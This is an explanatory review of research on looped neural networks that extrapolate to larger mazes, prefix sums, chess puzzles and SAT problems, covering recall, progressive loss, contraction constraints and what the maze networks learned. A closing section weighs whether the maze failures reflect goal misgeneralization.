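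On prefix sums, the networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on 40-bit and 44-bit strings. Looped networks with 44 layers solved 31% of the 40-bit strings, compared with 25% for feed-forward networks of the same depth. With more iterations, the looped networks solved more than 90% of the harder examples. The pattern was the same on chess, but the gains from extra iterations were much smaller.

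Extra iterations also widen the receptive field, the set of input positions that can influence an output, but this does not seem to explain the gains. A 68-layer feed-forward network is deep enough for every input bit of a 44-bit string to influence every later output bit, which takes only 43 layers. A looped network with 16 iterations has the same depth and receptive field, yet it extrapolates far better. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. These fitted the 32-bit training strings well, but the best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and the deepest networks did not achieve them.

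A second control used dilated filters, which sample positions further apart and so widen the receptive field without adding layers. Both kinds of maze network improved, but the gap between them grew. At 36 layers, the looped networks solved 50.5% of the 13×13 mazes and the feed-forward networks solved 26.5%.

The controls show that access to the whole input isn't enough for a network to solve larger problems. This is probably because no training answer depends on any bit over 31 places away, so training never requires a feed-forward network to carry a result further than that. A looped network reuses its block, so a step that works at the fifth iteration can be applied again at the fifteenth.

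### Overthinking and its two remedies

The extra iterations also caused errors. In one maze shown by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output was correct at the seventh and eighth iterations, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth. To work around this, they used the output from the iteration with the highest confidence. Bansal and colleagues found that this rule helped only slightly, and that accuracy could collapse entirely when the loop ran much longer than in training. This happened even on easy problems. Networks without recall that had trained on 32-bit strings solved 24-bit strings in fewer iterations, but lost the correct answers as the loop continued.

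Bansal and colleagues identified two reasons these networks can fail when run for many iterations. First, the original design supplies the problem only at the start. Each iteration can slightly distort the latent state, so after hundreds of iterations the network may no longer have an accurate copy of the problem. Second, training evaluates only the output after m iterations, so the block can learn behaviour that works at a particular iteration and fails at later ones.

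Recall addresses the first cause by feeding the problem x into the block along with the latent state φ:

φ_k = r([φ_{k−1}, x])

The square brackets mean that the network stacks the two arrays. One more convolutional layer then returns the result to the latent state's shape, so each iteration now has five layers instead of four.

For the second cause, they changed the training. The progressive loss trains the network to improve on a partial solution from any point in the run. For each batch of problems, the procedure is as follows:

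1. Draw a number n at random from 0 to m − 1, and then a number k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n iterations without tracking how the weights affected them, so that training cannot adjust the weights on the basis of these iterations.
3. Take the resulting latent state as a new starting point, run k more iterations, and measure the error in the answer. This error is the progressive loss.
4. Run m iterations from the beginning and measure the error in the usual way.
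5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) times the usual error plus α times the progressive loss.

With m = 30, the procedure might draw n = 12 and k = 9, so the network must turn the state left by the first 12 iterations into a correct answer in nine more. The next batch might require an answer in two iterations from the start, or in 20. Because this number keeps changing, counting iterations helps the network less than learning a step that always brings the state closer to the solution. The weight α was 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for prefix sums.

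### How far the networks extrapolate

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the easiest 600,000 chess puzzles, with at most 30 iterations, then tested them on 512-bit strings, 59×59 mazes and the next 100,000 chess puzzles. The table gives the highest average accuracy that each type of network reached at any number of iterations.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
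|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Looped | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Looped, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Looped, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Looped, recall and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

The networks succeeded on strings and mazes only with recall. On strings, the progressive loss left final accuracy about the same but cut the iterations needed to reach it from 466 to 237. On mazes, it raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points and made results much more consistent between runs.

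They also ran networks with both remedies for 2,000 iterations on 100 mazes of size 201×201 and solved 74%. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. One 801×801 maze took 20,000 iterations, equivalent to 100,004 layers. Accuracy on the smaller problems stayed level with more iterations, so a user could set a generous number of them without a halting rule.

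Bansal and colleagues computed these averages only from networks that reached 99% accuracy on their training problems. This excluded one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of all the chess networks, so the table shows what the method achieves when training succeeds.

Bansal and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment relevant to the time penalties used to teach networks when to halt. They encouraged networks to finish early by weighting errors at later iterations more heavily. The resulting networks solved only 72% of the 512-bit strings. Maze networks trained the same way solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones. Pressure to finish quickly on small problems may favour shortcuts that fail on large ones, although Bansal and colleagues say the question needs a more thorough study.

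*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) found both causes of overthinking on a different task, by removing components one at a time from a looped network that solves Sudoku. Without recall, the loop settled immediately into doing nothing and solved no puzzles. Without a training objective that favours fixed points, the state drifted and extra steps reduced accuracy.

### What happens when experimenters disturb the loop

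To see how a network with recall keeps its answer, Bansal and colleagues altered the latent state or the problem partway through a run. Most of these tests used 13×13 mazes. In one, they replaced the entire latent state with zeros after 50 iterations, by which point the network had solved the maze. In another, they replaced it with the state from 50 iterations on a different maze. They also added random noise to the state after the first iteration. The table shows the accuracy after each disturbance and, in brackets, the average number of iterations the network needed to reach a solution. The figures for zeros come from a version of the test that erased the state at the first iteration.

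| Network | No disturbance | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 87% (27.7) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Looped, progressive loss | 95% (16.9) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Looped, recall | 100% (23.5) | 100% (35.7) | 96% (35.0) | 97% (33.9) |
| Looped, recall and progressive loss | 100% (22.1) | 100% (25.1) | 100% (22.5) | 100% (28.8) |

Networks without recall could not recover when their latent state was erased or replaced, because that state held their only copy of the problem. Networks with recall rebuilt the correct answer from the problem alone. When these were trained with the progressive loss, starting from zeros took hardly any longer than an undisturbed run, and starting from the solution to a different maze took about seven extra iterations.

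Two other tests changed the problem but kept the network's state. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on a maze for 50 iterations, then moved the exit two steps closer to the start. The networks with recall corrected their answers within a few iterations. This is an easy test because the new route is the old one with its end removed. On a 48-bit prefix sum, they flipped one input bit after the network had solved the string. A flip changes the output at that position and every later one, so the number of changed outputs ranges from one for the last bit to 48 for the first. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end, which fits a procedure that passes a correction along the string at constant speed.

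Bansal and colleagues designed these tests around the hypothesis that the network continually compares its solution with the problem, which would give the loop the evaluation step that a search needs. But recovery does not require a comparison. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 moves any number toward 6, with no check on whether the current number is correct. A network that applies a local rule to the maze at every iteration could return to the right answer in the same way. Recovery does rule out procedures that depend on a count of iterations or on information stored only at the start. It shows that the loop's final state depends on the problem rather than the history of the run, a property that Anil and colleagues studied as path independence.

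A more recent test suggests that the latent state does more than store each pixel's answer. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports on a maze network with recall released by the original researchers. The network solved all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. On average, a pixel's answer last changed at iteration 6.2 on these mazes and at 19.7 on 33×33 mazes. When the experimenters froze each pixel's latent state at the moment its answer settled, the network solved none of the 9×9 mazes. This suggests that a pixel's state keeps changing in ways that other pixels need, even after its own answer is final. The evidence comes from one trained network, and the output map reads each pixel together with its neighbours, so freezing a pixel's state does not completely fix its answer.

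### Why training is unstable, and how to constrain it

The excluded runs point to a practical weakness, which Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) traced in *Rethinking Deep Thinking* to the size of the numbers in the latent state. They trained 30 small prefix-sum networks with recall and measured the spectral norm of each layer in the block, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch an input. The norms were typically above 1, so the state could grow at every iteration.

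If each iteration enlarges the state by 10%, the state is about 17 times larger after 30 iterations, which a network can tolerate. After 1,000 iterations, it is more than 10^41 times larger, a factor too large for a standard 32-bit number to store. A block can therefore look stable in training and fail when run for longer on a larger problem. Training was also erratic. Networks with few channels (the numbers stored at each position) often failed to learn the task. Wider networks were more likely to succeed, but their errors sometimes jumped sharply during training, and some runs never recovered.

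Bear and colleagues' solution is to make the block a contraction. A function c is a contraction if there is a constant K below 1 such that, for any two states v and w,

‖c(v) − c(w)‖ ≤ K × ‖v − w‖

The bars denote the size of the difference, and K is the Lipschitz constant. The halve-and-add-3 rule has K = 0.5, so runs that start from 0 and 10 are 10 apart, then 5, then 2.5. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeating any contraction converges to the same fixed point from every starting state.

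Their network, DT-L, keeps K below 1 by dividing the weights of each layer in the loop by slightly more than their spectral norm. The layer that brings in the original problem is exempt because it adds the same amount to every state, which leaves the distance between two states unchanged. A residual connection, which adds a group of layers' input to its output, would push K back above 1, so DT-L uses a weighted average of the two instead of their sum.

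They also keep K close to 1, since a strong contraction would erase information before it reached the positions that need it. In a 512-bit string, with five layers per iteration, the first bit needs roughly 100 iterations to influence the last answer. If K were 0.5, that influence would shrink by a factor of at least 2^100. With K at 0.99, more than a third of it could survive.

With only 32 channels, DT-L exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit strings in 28 of 30 training runs. The design of Bansal and colleagues did so in two of 30, although it had worked well with 400 channels. On mazes, Bear and colleagues had to train on 17×17 instances because DT-L networks trained on 9×9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that did not extend to larger ones. The theorem guarantees that the loop settles, but whether it settles on the right answer depends on training. Because the design guarantees convergence,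 it is less informative in DT-L than in a network with recall, which settles only if training has produced that behaviour.

Bear and colleagues also applied DT-L to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Of the tasks here, this one would benefit most from search. They trained the network to produce shorter tours without showing it any good ones. After training on 15 cities with 45 iterations, the network ran for 120 iterations on sets of 30. When distances were the same in both directions, its tours averaged 6.02 in length, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.50 for always going to the nearest unvisited city. The network had learned something useful that extended to larger instances, although Bear and colleagues say they do not fully understand its algorithm. Some of its performance came from the design, which ensured that every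 output was a valid tour and included a special transformation of the latent state.

### NeuralSolver

Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, obtained reliable extrapolation by changing the recurrent block. They used one convolutional layer with the gating mechanism of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. The network has recall, but they trained it without the progressive loss.

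The NeuralSolver paper compares its network with the design of Bansal and colleagues, training each ten times. Both solved essentially all 512-bit strings. On 59×59 mazes, NeuralSolver solved 100% in every run. The older design, trained with the progressive loss, averaged 91.1% with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, roughly what nine almost perfect runs and one almost complete failure would produce. NeuralSolver's maze network had 53,000 weights, and the older one had 784,000. NeuralSolver also needed smaller training problems, and could solve 512-bit strings after training on eight-bit ones.

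The difference was larger when Esteves and colleagues made the walls one pixel thick. On these mazes, the older design solved fewer than half of the large instances on average, even when trained on thin-walled ones, while NeuralSolver solved 99.97%. Bansal and colleagues' maze results may therefore depend on how the images are drawn as well as on how many iterations the loop runs.

Esteves and colleagues also tested tasks that require a single decision, such as which way to move next in a maze. In one example, parts of the latent state settled one after another over the iterations. The network's choice of move stayed uncertain until the tenth iteration, when the state around the starting square settled. After training on images up to 15 pixels wide, NeuralSolver chose the right move in every test maze 129 pixels wide, while the older design did so in 74% of them. NeuralSolver also made no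 mistakes on 100 images 512 pixels wide.

### Why chess is different

In all of this work, the networks extrapolate least on chess. NeuralSolver solved 84.3% of the harder puzzles, and the best networks of Bansal and colleagues solved 82.7%. DT-L performed about as well as the earlier design, and Bear and colleagues note that it seemed to reach the same ceiling. Bansal and colleagues also saw that ceiling on still harder puzzles, where recall and the progressive loss helped but did not remove it.

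One reason is that a chessboard is always the same size. In a larger maze or a longer string, information must travel further, and a network can use extra iterations to repeat the step it has learned. On a chessboard, seven layers, or at most two iterations, are enough for any square to influence any other. Further iterations can help only if they do something other than carry information across the board, such as working out replies to a move.

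The ratings may also be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs, as Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge. Ratings measure how often people fail, and people might fail because the winning line is long or because the first move looks unnatural. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a measure closer to computation for Sudoku, counting a puzzle as hard if solving it takes more than 38 backtracks, but it still divides chess puzzles by rating.

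The chess networks also seem to have learned a less general rule. Bansal and colleagues' best chess networks solved 99.3% of their training puzzles but only 94.2% of new puzzles of the same difficulty, while the corresponding gap on mazes and strings was practically zero. The chess networks had therefore memorised some of their answers, and memorised answers do not improve with more iterations. Memorising is easier in chess because the network has to give only the first move of the solution, which it can sometimes find by recognising a familiar pattern.

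The best evidence for something like search in chess comes from the intermediate outputs. In one puzzle described by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the network initially had equal confidence in every square. By the fifteenth iteration, it gave some weight to several rook moves and to a queen move that would give check. Later iterations raised its confidence in the rook and then in one destination. A search that compared candidate moves could produce this sequence, but so could a classifier that becomes more certain without working out what follows from any move. The researchers found it much harder to recognise a known algorithm in these outputs than in those for strings and mazes.

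## What the maze-solving networks learned

Mazes are easier to study than chess puzzles because people know several simple methods for solving them, and each fails on different mazes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, used these differences to investigate which method two maze networks had learned. One of the networks behaved almost exactly like dead-end filling, a method that solves a maze without considering any route.

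### Dead-end filling by hand

*The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) gives the small maze below as an example. A # is a wall, S is the start, E is the exit, and every other cell is open.

```
#######
#S..21#
###.###
#12...#
#####.#
#E....#
#######
```

Dead-end filling closes every open cell that has exactly one open neighbour, except the start and the exit, and repeats until no more cells close. The numbers in the maze give the round in which each cell closes. In the first round, the right end of the top corridor and the left end of the middle corridor each have one open neighbour, so both close. The cells beside them now have one open neighbour each, so they close in the second round. This leaves the two junctions with two open neighbours instead of three, so no more cells close. The 13 cells still open, out of the original 17, form the route.

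Closing a dead end never removes part of the route, because a path that entered a dead end would have to turn back. In a maze without loops, every cell off the route eventually becomes a dead end, so only the route remains.

Breadth-first search solves the same maze by exploring outwards from the start, marking the cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. At the third step it is following two partial routes, one to the right along the top corridor and one downwards. The first reaches a dead end at the fourth step. The second splits in the middle corridor, and its left branch reaches a dead end at the sixth step. The other branch reaches the exit at the twelfth step, and the method then traces the route back to the start. This is a simple form of search because it generates partial routes, checks whether each has reached the exit, and drops those that cannot continue. Dead-end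 filling, by contrast, closes a cell because of its neighbours alone, without proposing a route or checking whether the start connects to the exit. A convolutional network could in principle carry out either method, since both need only information from neighbouring cells.

The methods give different answers when a maze has a loop. Suppose we open the wall between the left end of the middle corridor and the exit. This creates an eight-step route alongside the old twelve-step one, and breadth-first search finds the shorter one. Dead-end filling closes the two cells at the right end of the top corridor and then stops, because every cell on the loop has at least two open neighbours. Its output contains both routes.

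Training on mazes does not always lead a network to work in the order of dead-end filling. Kim and No trained a small transformer without a loop to fill in the hidden cells of a maze's answer, one at a time and in any order. When the model filled in the cells it was most confident about first, it solved 93% of mazes whose route had an unbranched stretch of at least 60 cells. When they made the same model follow the order of dead-end filling, it solved all of them. But on mazes selected for stretches of at least 20 to 30 cells, the imposed order lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 95%.

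### How closely DT-Net matches dead-end filling

Two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, also interpret looped maze networks this way. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* bases this interpretation on pictures of a network's behaviour, and its writer learned only afterwards that the method had a name. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* gives the same rule for each iteration as above, with the start and goal exempt. Neither post measures how often the network and the rule agree.

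Knutson and colleagues made that measurement on two pretrained networks. DT-Net, the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues, uses recall and the progressive loss. PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, uses a numerical solver to look for a fixed point. Both networks have about 780,000 weights and learned from the same 50,000 mazes, which were 9×9 and had no loops.

They wrote a dead-end filling program and compared its outputs with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes where dead-end filling gave a wrong answer.

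When a maze has no loops, a network's agreement with the dead-end-filling program is little evidence of how the network works, because every correct method draws the same route. Agreement on mazes with loops rules out breadth-first search and any other method that finds a shortest route. It also counts against some methods that would keep only certain loops. For example, a method that kept every cell on some non-repeating route would erase a loop joined to the main route by a single corridor, because no route can go round the loop and return without repeating the corridor. Dead-end filling leaves such a loop in place. Where these loops are common, only a network that works like dead-end filling would match the program so often.

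Even so, this comparison covers only final outputs. Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, and they reserve a stronger claim for cases where the intermediate states match too. They cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and others as some evidence of this. If DT-Net does work by dead-end filling, then it spent the 20,000 iterations that Bansal and colleagues ran on an 801×801 maze closing dead ends, and never compared routes.

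PI-Net matched the program much less often. Its outputs usually resembled those of dead-end filling, but they were missing parts of the path on large mazes and mazes with many loops.

Intermediate outputs from other maze networks are also consistent with dead-end filling but don't confirm it. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output at the fourth iteration showed two routes leaving the red square, and by the seventh only the correct one remained. The network could have been comparing two candidate routes, but dead-end filling could produce the same outputs, because a long side branch stays partly open until the closures reach its base. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the wrong branch shrinks from its tip, as in dead-end filling, or fades along its whole length at once.

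Esteves and colleagues published similar pictures for NeuralSolver, their gated network, colouring each pixel by how far its latent state was from its value at the last iteration. In a 35×35 maze, the dead ends settled first, and at iteration 90 the pixels still changing traced the route from the player to the goal. They concluded that the network "appears to learn a parallel algorithm that starts with the dead ends". This is weaker evidence than the result for DT-Net because it consists of a few example mazes, none with loops, and no measure of agreement. Route pixels might also settle last under many procedures, because whether a pixel is on the route depends on distant parts of the maze.

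### Where the match breaks down

Earlier tests of DT-Net and PI-Net varied only maze size. Knutson and colleagues also varied where the start could be and whether the maze had loops.

Knutson and colleagues confirmed the earlier results on maze size. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but became less accurate above 59×59, where 3,000 iterations gave the same accuracy as 1,000. Its results also depended on how many past states its solver could store. With a limit of 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

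Less expectedly, the networks also did worse when the start position had more than one open neighbour. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues removed this restriction, DT-Net solved only 72% of 9×9 mazes and PI-Net 94%, although both had solved every 9×9 maze with a dead-end start. More iterations did not help. Accuracy fell further with each extra neighbour, but the share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew. Mistakes were often in the start cell or right beside it, though some outputs lacked large parts of the route.

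These mazes have no loops, so dead-end filling solves all of them. DT-Net must therefore have learned a different method, which gives the same answer as dead-end filling when the start is a dead end. One possibility is that it learned to treat any open cell next to the start as part of the route. This rule held in every training maze but fails when the start has a second open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they found no clear pattern in which mazes the networks solved.

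The researchers created loops by opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability, which they call percolation. Both networks' accuracy dropped rapidly as this probability rose. DT-Net kept the loops in its output, as dead-end filling does, and its output did not change after 30 iterations. Additional iterations had worked on much larger mazes because there were always more dead ends to close. On a maze with a loop, dead-end filling runs out of cells to close, and repeating it does not determine which of two routes to take.

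### Retraining on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different amounts of percolation. They reused the DT-Net design but replaced PI-Net, whose training code they found hard to adapt, with IT-Net, a simpler network of the same type. For comparison, they trained a 30-layer feed-forward network.

Training on mazes with a percolation of only 0.01 sharply raised overall accuracy on test mazes of many sizes and loop densities, especially for DT-Net. At that setting, about 15% of the training mazes had a loop. A 9×9 maze has 25 junctions and corners joined by 24 passages, which leaves 16 walls that could open. Each opens with probability 0.01, so the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.99^16.

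The retraining fixed much of the failure on loops, but the more loops the training set contained, the worse the networks extrapolated to larger mazes. DT-Net trained without loops solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Knutson and colleagues suggest that training with loops may lead DT-Net to imitate a different kind of algorithm, but they could not identify one. The retrained networks' outputs were less consistent, and their accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

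In their examples, DT-Net left whole loops in place, whereas IT-Net drew a single route. That route was the shortest possible in one maze, but in another it had a length of 11 when the shortest had a length of 8. Among networks trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net also did best on mazes with loops. Overall, though, DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well despite their different designs and training methods, which suggests that the training mazes mattered more than the choice of network.

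### Equilibrium networks and path independence

PI-Net and IT-Net are equilibrium networks, also called implicit networks. Instead of running its block for a set number of iterations, an equilibrium network defines its answer as a fixed point z* of the block f for the problem x:

z* = f(x, z*)

The network can look for z* by repeating the block or by using a root-finding method, which looks for a state where f(x, z) − z is zero. The root-finding method uses earlier attempts to choose the next one, so it can take larger steps than plain repetition.

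Training can also skip the path to the fixed point. With w standing for the weights, the fixed point changes with them at the rate

dz*/dw = (I − ∂f/∂z)^(−1) × ∂f/∂w

where I is the identity matrix and the derivatives are taken at z*. For example, let the block multiply a single number by a weight w and add 3. At w = 0.5 the fixed point is 6. Here ∂f/∂z is 0.5 and ∂f/∂w is the state itself, 6, so the rate is 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12. Raising w to 0.51 should therefore raise the fixed point by about 0.12, and the true new value is 3 / 0.49 ≈ 6.12. The calculation uses only the final state, so the training procedure need not store the states before it.

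Anil and colleagues wanted to know when such networks benefit from extra computation. They contrast weather simulation with gradient descent. Running a weather simulation for longer does not improve its forecast for a given day, because each state depends on the one before. Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, gets closer to the bottom of a bowl-shaped function from any starting point, so a harder problem needs only more steps. They call processes like gradient descent path independent, and they expected networks that fit their training data with such a process to make better use of extra iterations. Under their definition, a path-independent process can settle into a cycle as well as a fixed point.

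To measure path independence, researchers run a network on two problems until each state settles, then run it again on each problem, starting from the other problem's final state. They compute the cosine similarity between each problem's new and original final states, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The average similarity is the asymptotic alignment score.

They checked the score by searching for starting states that would make a network fail. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% from the usual start and none from the worst starts they found. A network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze in both tests.

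The correlation between path independence and accuracy held across networks with different depths, training methods and solvers, as long as the networks ran for long enough. Some other feature of the networks could have caused both, so Anil and colleagues changed the training. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, starting half of the examples from random states, and in a separate experiment varied the number of iterations at random. Each change raised both path independence and accuracy on longer strings. A training penalty on path independence lowered both. Some of the networks trained with random starts had only six layers and did poorly at their training depth, but solved every string of the training length when they ran for longer.

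These experiments support a causal link on prefix sums. But path independence only means that the final state doesn't depend on the start, so a network can reach the same wrong answer from every start. PI-Net was trained with random starting states and random depths, and it still failed on some of the larger mazes and on mazes with loops.

### Fixed points and cycles

Bansal and colleagues suspected that their networks succeed because they converge to fixed points, but Anil and colleagues found counterexamples. One maze network ended in different limit cycles when they ran it by plain repetition and with a root-finding method, yet it solved 99.98% of mazes with the first method and 99.97% with the second. The cycles were small, with successive states differing by 0.5% to 1.5% of the state's size.

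Knutson and colleagues measured how common such cycles are. They ran DT-Net and PI-Net on 100 loop-free mazes at each size, discarded the first 3,000 latent states, and examined the shape formed by the next 400. Their method places a ball around each state and counts the separate pieces of the combined shape (the Betti number B0) and the holes that a loop could enclose (B1). Very small balls leave every distinct state as its own piece, and very large ones merge everything, so the researchers counted only features that persist over a wide range of ball sizes.

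A fixed point gives one piece and no hole. A two-point cycle, in which the state jumps back and forth between two locations, gives two pieces and no hole. In a two-loop cycle the state alternates between two rings, which gives two pieces and two holes. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net seldom did, as the number of mazes out of 100 shows:

| Maze size | Fixed point | Two-point cycle | Two-loop cycle | Other |
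|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

The cycles did not affect correctness. DT-Net solved all of its loop-free mazes, although it never reached a fixed point on the larger ones. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every 69×69 maze and still got some wrong. A latent state holds many more numbers than the answer does, so the output map sends many different states to the same picture. If every state in a cycle gives the right picture, training does not favour stopping at one of them.

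Many equilibrium networks halt when the state changes by less than some small amount. In a two-point cycle, the change at each iteration equals the distance between the two points, so this rule would keep DT-Net running long after its answer became correct.

### A wrong algorithm or a wrong goal?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be due to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. One example is Hubinger and colleagues' agent that navigates competently to red furniture instead of doors. In the training mazes, a network that removes dead ends scores as well as one that finds the shortest route, and Knutson and colleagues speculate that training selects the simplest algorithm that fits.

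The training data were ambiguous because each maze had only one route, so "draw the shortest route", "draw a route" and "draw everything that isn't a dead end" all gave the same answer. As *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* points out, a network trained on such mazes has to find a path, but nothing in its training rewards a short one.

It is harder to show that DT-Net has any of these as its goal. One could describe it as using a poor algorithm to find shortest routes, or as using a perfect algorithm to keep everything that isn't a dead end. Both descriptions predict the same output on every maze, with or without loops, because the second target is defined by what the algorithm does. If an experimenter blocked the usual path of the agent that goes to red furniture, and the agent found another way round, its target would explain something that a fixed habit would not.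 DT-Net appears to apply one rule to every maze, so a goal adds nothing to an account of its behaviour.

Dead-end filling is not an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because it neither searches through possible outputs nor represents an objective. The same post calls its network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but moving the start or the exit changes only which two cells the rule leaves open. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* separates search, which considers future steps in the maze, from heuristics, such as memorised solutions to recurring patterns. Dead-end filling fits neither category well, because it considers no future steps but is exact on every maze without loops.

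A misdirected goal of this kind cannot explain DT-Net's failures on mazes where the start has several neighbours. Dead-end filling produces the shortest route on those mazes, but DT-Net draws something else, so its abilities did not carry over to them.

The evidence for a wrong goal would be stronger if researchers found a part of the network that represents its target and showed that changing this part redirects the same procedure. Knutson and colleagues did not look for such a part. Their retraining on mazes with loops comes closest to a test because it changed which target was rewarded. If DT-Net had a general maze-solving ability aimed at the wrong target, this retraining might have redirected that ability and left it intact. Instead, the retrained networks handled loops better and large mazes worse, as would happen if training had replaced the procedure.

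## NeuroSAT: a message-passing network that solves satisfiability problems

One local rule solves any maze without loops, but nobody knows such a rule for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. A recurrent network that solves SAT problems is therefore a better place to look for learned search. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained such a network, called NeuroSAT, and concluded that it had learned to search even though no search procedure was built in. Later studies differ on what its iterations compute.

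### Satisfiability

Here is a small problem with three variables, a, b and c:

1. a or b
2. not a, or c
3. not b, or not c
4. not b, or c

Each line is a clause, and each entry in a clause, such as "a" or "not a", is a literal. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. Clauses 3 and 4 cannot both hold if b is true, so b must be false. Clause 1 then requires a to be true, and clause 2 requires c to be true. This is the only one of the eight possible assignments that satisfies every clause. Adding a fifth clause, "not a, or not c", would make the problem unsatisfiable, meaning that it has no solution.

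Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so 40 variables allow about a trillion. Checking one assignment is quick, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a solution in every case. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a computer can translate any search for an efficiently checkable answer into a SAT problem. This makes SAT a standard test of search. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware and software and to plan schedules. The strongest solvers use backtracking, in which they set a variable, deduce what follows, and undo the choice if it leads to a contradiction.

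### The network and its training

NeuroSAT turns a formula into a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause. The example above has six literal nodes and four clause nodes. Links connect each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. Every node holds a vector of 128 numbers, and these vectors make up the latent state.

In each iteration, each clause first adds up messages from its literals and updates its vector. Each literal then adds up messages from its clauses and updates its own vector, also taking into account the vector of its negation. The network uses the same weights for every node and every iteration, so once trained it can run on a formula of any size for any number of iterations. Messages travel along the formula's links, so the problem enters at every iteration and the network has recall. After the last iteration, the network computes a score,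 which Selsam and colleagues call a vote, from each literal's vector. The average vote is the network's estimate of whether the formula is satisfiable.

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT only on whether each formula was satisfiable, without showing it solutions. To stop the network from relying on crude statistics, they generated formulas in pairs. For each pair, a program added random clauses until the formula became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause. This made the formula satisfiable again, because any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses had to make every literal in the last clause false. With 40 variables, the two formulas in a pair each have almost 200 clauses and differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

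The network trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running 26 iterations on each. On new formulas with 40 variables, it gave the right answer 85% of the time. It was right on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of satisfiable ones.

### Decoding a solution

The votes suggest why the errors are so lopsided. On a satisfiable formula, almost every literal at first votes weakly for "unsatisfiable". A few switch, then nearly all change to a confident "satisfiable", and the state stops changing. When the network answers "unsatisfiable", the votes stay weak throughout. Selsam and colleagues inferred that the network answers "satisfiable" only once it has found a solution.

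The experimenters could usually extract that solution. When the votes switch, the literals' vectors separate into two clusters, one for true literals and one for false. The network doesn't indicate which cluster is which, so the experimenters tried both assignments and checked each against the formula. This gave a valid solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, almost as many as the 73% that the network labelled correctly. The vote therefore acts somewhat like a check on whether the latent state contains a solution, although the network was never trained to produce one.

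### Larger and different problems

NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 iterations, and 25% in about four times as many. Selsam and colleagues also translated questions about small graphs into SAT, such as whether three colours are enough to give linked nodes different colours. The network had trained only on random formulas, but with 512 iterations it solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable problems this produced.

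Extra iterations have limits. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, trained simplified variants of NeuroSAT to output assignments directly. A network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables, and run for at most 100 iterations at test time, solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, 48% with 100, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. Training on up to 100 variables raised the success rate at 400 variables to 37%.

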